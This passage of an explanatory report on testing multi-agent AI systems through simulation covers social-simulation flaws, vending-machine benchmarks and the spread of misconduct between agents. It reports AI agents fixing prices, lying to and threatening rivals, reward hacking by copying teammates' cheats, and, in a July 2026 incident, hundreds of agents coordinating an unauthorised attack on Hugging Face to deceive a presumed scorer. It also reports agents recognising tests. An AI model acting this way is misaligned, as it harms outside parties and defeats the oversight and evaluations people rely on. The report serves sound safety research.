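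The word "crime" also covered different acts. Most crimes in the rebuilt town were acts of intimidation. Akkil and colleagues defined crimes as punches, thefts and arson, although they seem to have counted Kade's threat as a violation.

### When the prompt already contains the result

Anchor's orders are an example of a common fault in simulated societies. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined 42 studies that used groups of language models to simulate people. They named six principles, whose initials form the title, and a fault that results from breaking each one:

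- **Profile:** the agents are copies with no differences in background, so they agree too easily.
- **Interaction:** the agents never meet. The researcher simply tells one model what "ten others" chose.
- **Memory:** the agents keep no lasting record of what has happened to them.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt tells the agents to behave in the way that the study then reports as a finding.
- **Unawareness:** the model can recognise the experiment and act out the expected result.
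- **Realism:** the researchers check their results against a theory instead of records of real people.

Only three of the 34 studies that could be assessed avoided all six faults. Given the instructions from these studies, five models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment 47.6% of the time.

They then repeated five of the experiments with some of the faults removed. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing opinions. Without it, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In a game in which agents passed a message down a line, the message changed faster without an instruction to be accurate. Agents also followed the majority less when they had to learn the others' opinions through discussion instead of reading a tally.

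The fourth experiment tested a theory that groups of three settle into stable patterns of friends and enemies, such as two friends sharing an enemy. The share of groups in such a pattern fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share by about 26 points, while adding conversation alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the drop didn't happen just because the task was harder. Some agents in the original version had cited the theory by name in their reasoning.

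Some results remain after the faults are removed. In the fifth experiment, agents chose friends after talking to them rather than after seeing how many friends everyone had, and the resulting network looked more like real Twitter data.

These principles apply to studies that draw conclusions about people. In a test of AI agents, using identical copies of an agent or a leading instruction is a flaw only if the deployed system won't also use them.

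### Conclusions that a bullet list can overturn

A realistic-looking simulation can still give a conclusion that depends on a trivial detail. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent's description said it was strategic and wanted to maximise its own payoff. The agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bullet list than when it was a plain paragraph.

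The same change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had little effect on GPT-5.2.

Not every such change is a defect. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social media users arguing about AI regulation. When users started with slightly more connections to people who agreed with them, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks also differ in how many like-minded people users are connected to, so we can use the result to see which networks the conclusion applies to. Ye and colleagues call this kind of conclusion "scope-limited". A conclusion about cooperation that depends on bullet points can't be justified in the same way, and they call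 that kind "implementation-sensitive".

### Checking one conclusion at a time

Suppose the insurer's simulation suggests that claims agents approve more forged invoices when they can see one another's decisions. To check whether this conclusion is robust, the evaluator could:

1. Write down the conclusion and decide what result would count against it.
2. Run the original simulation at least ten times with and without visible decisions, and report every run.
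3. Reword the prompts without changing their meaning, for example by turning a list into a paragraph or reordering the instructions.
4. Repeat the comparison with other models, including at least one from a different company.
5. Change the rules one at a time, starting with any that production won't have, such as a reward for agreeing.
6. Report which of these changes the conclusion survived, which reversed it, and which the evaluator didn't try.

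Hyland-Wood and colleagues predicted that using a signed record to prove reports would lead to fewer crimes than relying on witnesses in at least three of five pairs of runs. This was a weak test, because the prediction would come true half the time even if the record made no difference. The runs with the record had fewer crimes in three pairs in the second study and four in the third, and four or more would happen by chance 19% of the time.

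Their third study, though, is a good example of the fifth step. In the second study, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few did. When the researchers let agents report from anywhere, the share of crimes reported rose from 16% to 32% with witnesses and from 4% to 33% with signed records. Anchor still committed 86% of the crimes, and the typical delay between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. So the finding that punishment didn't stop Anchor held after a change that could have overturned it.

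Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Three wordings, three models and three sets of rules, with ten runs per combination, would take 270 runs for each version of the town. Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point would take 70. At $14 a run, the highest spending limit in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' third study, the full plan would cost $3,780 and the smaller one $980. The cheaper plan will miss effects that appear only when two things change together.

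### A simulated shop and a real one

A conclusion that holds under all these changes could still be wrong about the real world. The company Andon Labs has run vending machines both in simulation and in real offices, which allows a rough comparison.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, managing inventory and setting prices. Each task is simple, but the agents often did worse as a run went on. The simulation covers a single machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with 20 machines, reports that *Vending-Bench* uses a second agent for the physical work.

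In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Customers could talk to it through Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that the agent claimed for a while to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees also goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

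An agent that only orders, stocks and prices can't fail in that last way. The employees could ask for things a sensible shop wouldn't stock and then argue about the price. But the problem may have been worse in the real shop than it would be elsewhere, because people who work at an AI company probably enjoy teasing an AI shopkeeper more than most customers would. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or related businesses, so adding locations didn't remove this bias. The agents could also pay Andon Labs to restock the machines, which a shop elsewhere would have to arrange for itself.

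Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the simulation that draws on these deployments. This version adds complications such as suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, and averages each model's score over five simulated years. It is probably a better guide to real shops than the first version, but a high score doesn't show that an agent could resist a group of employees asking for tungsten.

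### Cartels that come and go

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that typically four agents each start with $500 and sell to the same customers for a simulated year. They can see one another's prices and send emails. They are told to run a profitable business, but the researchers found no instructions that encouraged or forbade deception or collusion.

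Several Claude models behaved badly there. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed the misconduct on two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the misconduct disappeared.

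Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors had. It found none of the earlier deception or attempts to gain power, and the model also performed worse in both the Arena and the single-agent test. This is fairly good evidence that training caused much of the misconduct, because the Arena still gave agents the same opportunities. It isn't conclusive, since a new model version usually differs from the previous one in other ways too.

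The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had also coordinated prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

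A prediction of the next Claude model's behaviour based on the Opus 4.8 results would have been wrong within weeks. The office machines don't show whether real agents would form cartels, because they were in different companies' offices and didn't compete for the same customers. Fable 5 also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before doing it, so it apparently suspected that the market wasn't real. That makes its behaviour with real competitors even harder to predict.

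### Live communities with people in them

Researchers could check a simulated society against communities of agents on the real internet. AI Village, run by the research project AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, email accounts and a group chat. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight.

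Some of its failures depended on the outside world. While working on a project to reduce poverty, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The charity sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents saved it in their memories as evidence that the tool was useful, and later told other people that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million people. A simulated charity that always gave a clear yes or no might never have caused this error.

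But people set most of the goals in the Village and correct the agents' mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once kept promising to make progress, then stopped 80 minutes early and resumed work only after repeated reminders. The Village eventually introduced automatic reminders for idle agents, so later logs would understate how often agents give up when nobody reminds them. Corrections don't always work. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting.

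Logs that include human intervention are still useful, since production agents usually have supervisors too. But an evaluator needs to know when people stepped in and what they said, so that the simulation can include similar help. Leaving out the periods with interventions would bias the results, because people tend to step in when something is going wrong.

This is harder with Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Its agents have human owners who can tell them what to post, and outsiders usually can't see those instructions. A dramatic post may be an owner's idea, and a long chain of replies may come partly from agents copying one another and partly from owners joining in a joke. The imitation of Moltbook in *Does Safety Molt?* had only fictional owners. If leaks were more common on the real network than in the imitation, an evaluator couldn't tell from the posts alone whether the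 simulated agents were too careful or the real owners had encouraged the leaks.

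## Misconduct spreading between agents: experiments and the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being asked to, and many joined after reading messages from other agents. Researchers have also measured in experiments how readily misconduct spreads between agents, so evaluators can compare simulated spread with a real case. The comparison is rough because the main experiments appeared after the incident and none was designed to forecast it.

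### Ideas bred to spread

An idea could spread through a group of agents much as a computer virus does, if the agents that adopt it also pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested this with six agents that shared a coding project and had 30 turns each. One agent could only send messages to the others, and its system prompt gave it a cause and urged it to win them over. Two kinds of cause were harmless (the welfare of whales and of AI systems) and two were harmful (world domination by one country and by AI).

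The researchers developed the prompts by evolutionary search. In each generation, a language model rewrote the candidates, and the researchers kept those that had won over the most agents. At the end of a run, each agent learned that its context was about to be erased and could save notes for later. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly argued for the cause.

Harmless causes spread in nearly every model. Support for AI domination spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents dropped their coding work and often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Few agents took up a cause when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the other four.

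In another set-up, agents met in pairs and forgot their conversations between meetings, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files. The researchers also bred instructions to take actions, such as deleting a user's files. Agents that had copied these into their own standing instructions passed them on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved them elsewhere. The average, weighted by how many agents were in each group, was about 50%, so an instruction would tend to spread if each agent carrying it met more than two others.

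Several things slowed the spread. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to breed ideas that could overcome the warning. Agents with coding tasks often focused on those tasks and did not pass the idea on. Agents were also more suspicious when they thought they were on a social network. In an imitation of Moltbook, the breeding method produced no idea that spread through posts alone, and the researchers found no sign of a very successful self-spreading idea on the real site.

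Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that such ideas are a real but currently limited threat, partly because they take a lot of work to create and often fail with a different model. They also cautioned that the runs were short, most agents had little prior context, and every idea came from the breeding process instead of arising naturally.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent may be more willing to copy something that helps with its own work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't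 complete the task.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the jump from 7% to 94% comes from a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment with the same model, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The effect of seeing the cheat is therefore probably closer to 52 percentage points than to 87. Adding an accepted cheat also raised the rate for GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%.

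Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted suggests to an agent that cheating is allowed and shows it how to cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the apparent permission matters. But many agents still copied the cheat, apparently needing only the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

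In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A test that used only the experimenters' cheats as stand-ins would have found less than a quarter as much copying.

Warnings worked less well than in *Mind Viruses*. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Warnings may have worked better in *Mind Viruses* because of their timing and source, since Papadopoulos and colleagues put them in the agents' own instructions before the agents met anyone infected. If the insurer's claims software automatically marks a badly handled claim as "approved", a later objection from one agent may not stop the others from handling claims the same way.

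Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours and no label showed that a cheat had been accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of that difference may have arisen because agents in the same network shared a problem, and some problems were easier to cheat on. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In a different experiment, though, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

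These rates can't be applied to agents in general because about 80% of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so not every Claude model is resistant.

### An epidemic model without an outbreak

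Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, have proposed a way to connect such rates to the fate of a whole group. In Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, agents are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, as in models of disease. If all agents are alike, the average number of others that one infected agent infects is

R₀ = (λ / γ) × q

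λ is the rate at which an infected agent passes its work to others, γ is the rate at which an infected agent corrects itself or is stopped, and q is the probability that a recipient continues the misconduct. Misconduct can spread widely if R₀ is above 1, the same threshold that applied to leaks earlier.

The model also separates starting misconduct from joining it. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting misconduct, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. The outcome then depends mostly on how the others respond.

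Wu and colleagues didn't fit the model to the July incident or any other outbreak. Their only data on behaviour come from single handoffs in 20 invented scenarios. Four language models caused harm in 0–5% of runs on normal tasks, and in 40–95% of runs when they took over a task with the harmful action already under way. The second condition was a severe test because the language model received the earlier misconduct as its own history, followed by the word "Continue". A note from another agent may be easier to ignore.

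Even if we treat those percentages as values of q, we can't tell from them whether misconduct would spread. For it to spread with q at 40%, each infected agent would have to hand its work to more than 2.5 others before recovering. With q at 95%, the threshold is just over one. Wu and colleagues say that measuring λ and γ requires experiments on whole groups of agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) does estimate R from groups, though these were also simulated. It finds that each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, and that a few agents caused most of the infections.

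### What the OpenAI agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of a real case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had sent one another.

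On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved in the required way, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared system, and one left a request for help there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

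Most of them weren't simply trying to steal answers. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how it worked. OpenAI apparently used no such scorer, so they had gone to great lengths to deceive a check that didn't exist. The investigators had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

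| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and they warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

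The agents' reasoning and actions do show social influence. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes after teammates pressed them to keep a promise. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it.

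A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and took no part. Another avoided interfering with Hugging Face's running machines because of ethical concerns, but continued the rest of the attack. When an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher from a compromised system, a teammate vetoed it and the first agent obeyed. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

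The rate of misconduct depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% took part in it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers were only 3.5% of them. All 700 also belonged to a single connected group, so they are evidence about one outbreak rather than 700 independent decisions. The use of a board was less unusual than the attack. OpenAI says that agents had used similar boards in training since May, and agents built new ones within days after OpenAI erased an earlier one.

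The incident also doesn't show how such a group recovers. Most agents on the board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs.

### Was this a failed prediction?

*Mind Viruses* appeared in August, so its conclusion wasn't a forecast of the July incident. It also didn't give a rate at which agents would join an attack, or a production setting in which to check it. Still, anyone who read "currently limited" as a judgement on all misconduct that spreads between agents would have been badly wrong, and the differences between the studies and the incident help explain why.

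| | Papadopoulos and colleagues | Vaid | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spread | Causes and instructions unrelated to the agents' tasks | Code that passes a faulty test | Plans for beating a scorer |
| How it started | Researchers bred and planted it | Researchers planted it in most experiments | A stuck agent asked for help |
| Largest group and duration | Six agents for 30 turns, or chains of pairs | 256 agents for five rounds | About 1,200 agents over five days |
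| Main models | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | An internal OpenAI research model |

The most important difference is probably the incentive. In *Mind Viruses*, having a task protected agents by distracting them from the cause, whereas at OpenAI, having an impossible task led agents to look for help. An evaluator who had concluded from *Mind Viruses* that busy agents are safer would have got the direction of the effect at OpenAI wrong.

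Safeguards differed too. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models with reduced refusals on cybersecurity. Fewer refusals may well have increased the share of agents that attacked. The lack of monitoring probably affected how long the attack lasted more than how many agents took part, because the agents rarely considered whether people might be watching. We should therefore predict less misconduct in normal deployment, with both safeguards on, but we can't tell from the incident how much less.

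Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents inclined to misbehave more than it corrupted well-behaved ones. The investigation can't settle this because it covers only agents that used the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a method that worked, which does suggest some influence. As in Vaid's experiments, though, the report gave the others a method as well as an example.

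Finally, the models had different training. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI's agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (September 2026) tried to reproduce the misconduct with publicly available models, placing one real agent among scripted ones and running each situation 64 times per model. The real agents very often tried to access outside systems. In one task, GLM 5.2 expressed reservations about hacking in only 2 of 64 runs, but about making up data in 47.

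Asking other agents for help was much harder to reproduce, but it became far more common when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent had been trained to collaborate. A sentence is a crude substitute for training, but the result suggests that a test with ordinary models could easily have missed the step that turned agents cheating separately into a group. Versions of the same model also differed in how often they reasoned about other agents. In a task where agents could share their findings, GLM 5.2 reasoned about its peers 2% of the time and GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time.

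Slocum and colleagues had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but they had to guess what the real agents had read on the board. They say this guess is the part of their version most likely to be unfaithful. In rare cases, GLM 5.3 warned the other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. Those agents were scripts, so the experiment couldn't show whether this suspicion would spread.

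### Hard to simulate, or a different thing?

Anderson suggests that the low risk found in *Mind Viruses* might be evidence that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Researchers would have to plant the kinds of ideas that actually arise and spread in large groups, and they may not know which ones do. Alternatively, the experiments may have been sound but measured something else, since persuading an agent to adopt a new cause is different from showing it a shortcut to a goal it already has.

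The existing evidence favours the second explanation. Vaid's set-up was at least as artificial as the one in *Mind Viruses*, yet a useful cheat spread to nearly every agent in some conditions. Unrelated causes don't seem to have spread very well on the real Moltbook, which is far larger than any of these simulations. But the studies used different models, so the comparison is weak. The two explanations also overlap, because choosing what to plant is part of designing a simulation. Planting a useful cheat was a more obvious idea in November than it would have been before July.

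An experiment could separate them by using one model throughout and varying both the idea and the setting:

| Group | Expected if small simulations miss real spread | Expected if the experiments measured a different thing |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents, unrelated cause | Little spread | Little spread |
| Six agents, useful cheat | Little spread | Wide spread |
| Hundreds of agents for days, unrelated cause | Wide spread | Little spread |
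| Hundreds of agents for days, useful cheat | Wide spread | Wide spread |

The results in the two middle rows would settle the question. To test Anderson's point about naturally arising ideas, the researchers could also take messages that agents wrote in the large groups and plant them in the small ones. If these messages spread much better than the bred ideas did, the problem with the small simulations was their content rather than their size.

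The researchers should randomly choose which agents can see the message board, and include agents that have no reason to cheat because their tasks are solvable. Comparing agents with and without access would then measure the board's influence separately from the agents' existing inclination to cheat. Some boards could describe a method of cheating without saying that anyone had used it, which would help separate the effect of learning the method from the effect of thinking that cheating is allowed because others have done it.

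Such an experiment must use fake targets and have no connection to the internet. It also needs many separate groups, because each group counts as only one replicate. Suppose each row has ten groups, and misconduct spreads widely in nine groups in one row but only two in the other. A difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Access to the model is a bigger obstacle. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI told the investigators was no longer available even to its own researchers. Anyone running the experiment would have to use a different model trained to work with other agents, and the result would apply to the July agents only to the extent that the two models were trained alike.

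## Forecasting from production records and correcting with real runs

Slocum and colleagues had to guess what OpenAI's agents had read on the message board. A company with its own production records doesn't have to guess as much, because it can start a test from situations its agents have already met. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced such a method, called deployment simulation, in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the experiments behind it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

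### Real conversations, new replies

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. Keep each one up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has been tracking.
4. Freeze the instructions for the language model that grades the replies, then count how often each kind of misconduct occurs. These rates are the forecast.
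5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Without the freeze, a developer could redefine "lying" after seeing how much of it there was.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate, and nine of other behaviour, such as lying about tools. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not carry over to an insurer's agents. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved their software and registered new ones after release but before looking at the outcomes.

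They compared the method with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that the previous model's rates would not change.

| Test | Deployment simulation | Difficult prompts | Previous rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | – |
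| Right direction, all changes in the same categories | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | – |
| Closer rate for GPT-5.4, where it changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | – | 3 of 11 |
| Closer rate for GPT-5.4, where it changed less | 3 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

The first row gives the main result, 92% against 54%, pooled across three releases. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties. No model produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so they predicted no change.

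Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are about a hundred times as common as others in every release. Calculated from the published rates, GPT-5.4's real rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

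Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast better overall than the previous rates, but the planned test did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in categories where rates changed a lot. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which ones they are.

Individual forecasts ranged from very accurate to wrong about the direction of change. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2.

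The search for new misconduct would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The researchers know of no other new kind of misconduct from this period, so the search has been tested on only one case. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment is wrong or because users have started to ask for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these after release by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Call the original forecast A, the simulated rate with the new openings B, and the production rate C. Then

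C / A = (B / A) × (C / B)

The first factor is the effect of the openings, and the second is the effect of the environment. The insurer might forecast leaks in 1% of claims, get 1.5% when it simulates the new claims, and find 4.5% in production. The new claims then account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 3. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, the two errors partly cancel.

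With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software and the production system, which they have since addressed.

An evaluator can also check the environment before release by simulating the old model on its own openings and comparing the result with the old production rates. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5.6 system card and found a median error of 1.5-fold. It also reported that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. Evaluators who improve the software should keep the old version running until they have scored the old forecasts.

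Errors from the openings are harder to prevent. Misconduct rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this variation. Outside evaluators usually have no recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 openings from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own records. Forecasts based on WildChat still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

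### Suspicion and simulated tools

Openings taken from real conversations give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

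GPT-5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test slightly less often in simulation (0.007% of conversations) than in production (0.018%). One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors arouse suspicion, which would explain the difference.

For agents, the environment has to include those tools. To keep the unreleased model away from live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past responses from the same tools, and consult network services without changing anything. Together, these aids raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

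A judge could still miss a difference that affects safety, so comparing misconduct rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the simulated rates were roughly within the error bars of the real rates. The simulation predicted more severe misconduct from GPT-5.6 Sol than from its predecessor, and OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use found increases of a similar size.

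OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misconduct in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Treating the two counts as independent gives an estimated reduction of 30% to 69%. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. The close match for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for newer agents.

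Production records also contain few unusual situations. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra faced difficult, simulated cybersecurity challenges after earlier attempts had failed. It acted against targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about this behavior by replaying routine coding tasks.

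### In a group, the other agents answer back

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but only one user could react in those conversations.

Suppose the insurer's old claims agent asked the checking agent, "Is this invoice valid?" and the checker replied, "Yes." The new version asks for the customer's whole file instead. The recorded "Yes" doesn't answer that request, and the evaluator can't tell from the log whether the checker would have sent the file. The evaluator will count no leak if they stop at the new request, and will study a conversation that could not have happened if they keep the old reply.

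*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's answers and then replays the user's later messages as recorded. This can show how sensitive the outcome is to that answer, given those messages, but it leaves out how the user would have reacted to the change. The omission can be serious because, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out, a step with almost no direct effect can still have a large total effect by changing what happens at a later step. *MACIE* (2025) uses a learned model to supply the other agents' reactions, so simulated agents again stand in for the real ones.

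The alternative is to restore the whole group to its state at a chosen moment and run every agent forward. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this to find the causes of failures. It edits a suspicious message or plan in a log, keeps everything before it, and reruns everything after it. With one agent framework, this turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes. The method requires a saved copy of each agent's state, and *DoVer* doesn't cover logs from agents that work asynchronously, as an insurer's agents sharing a chat channel probably would.

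Rerunning a group of agents changes its behaviour even if nobody edits anything. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 games of Werewolf, in which seven players try to identify the hidden killers among them. The researchers restarted each day of each game with one player's messages reworded in simpler or more elaborate language. Reruns with no rewording changed 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of their night-time actions. Rewording added about two percentage points to the changed votes, which could be chance. Without the unedited reruns, the researchers might have concluded that rewording changed 16% of votes.

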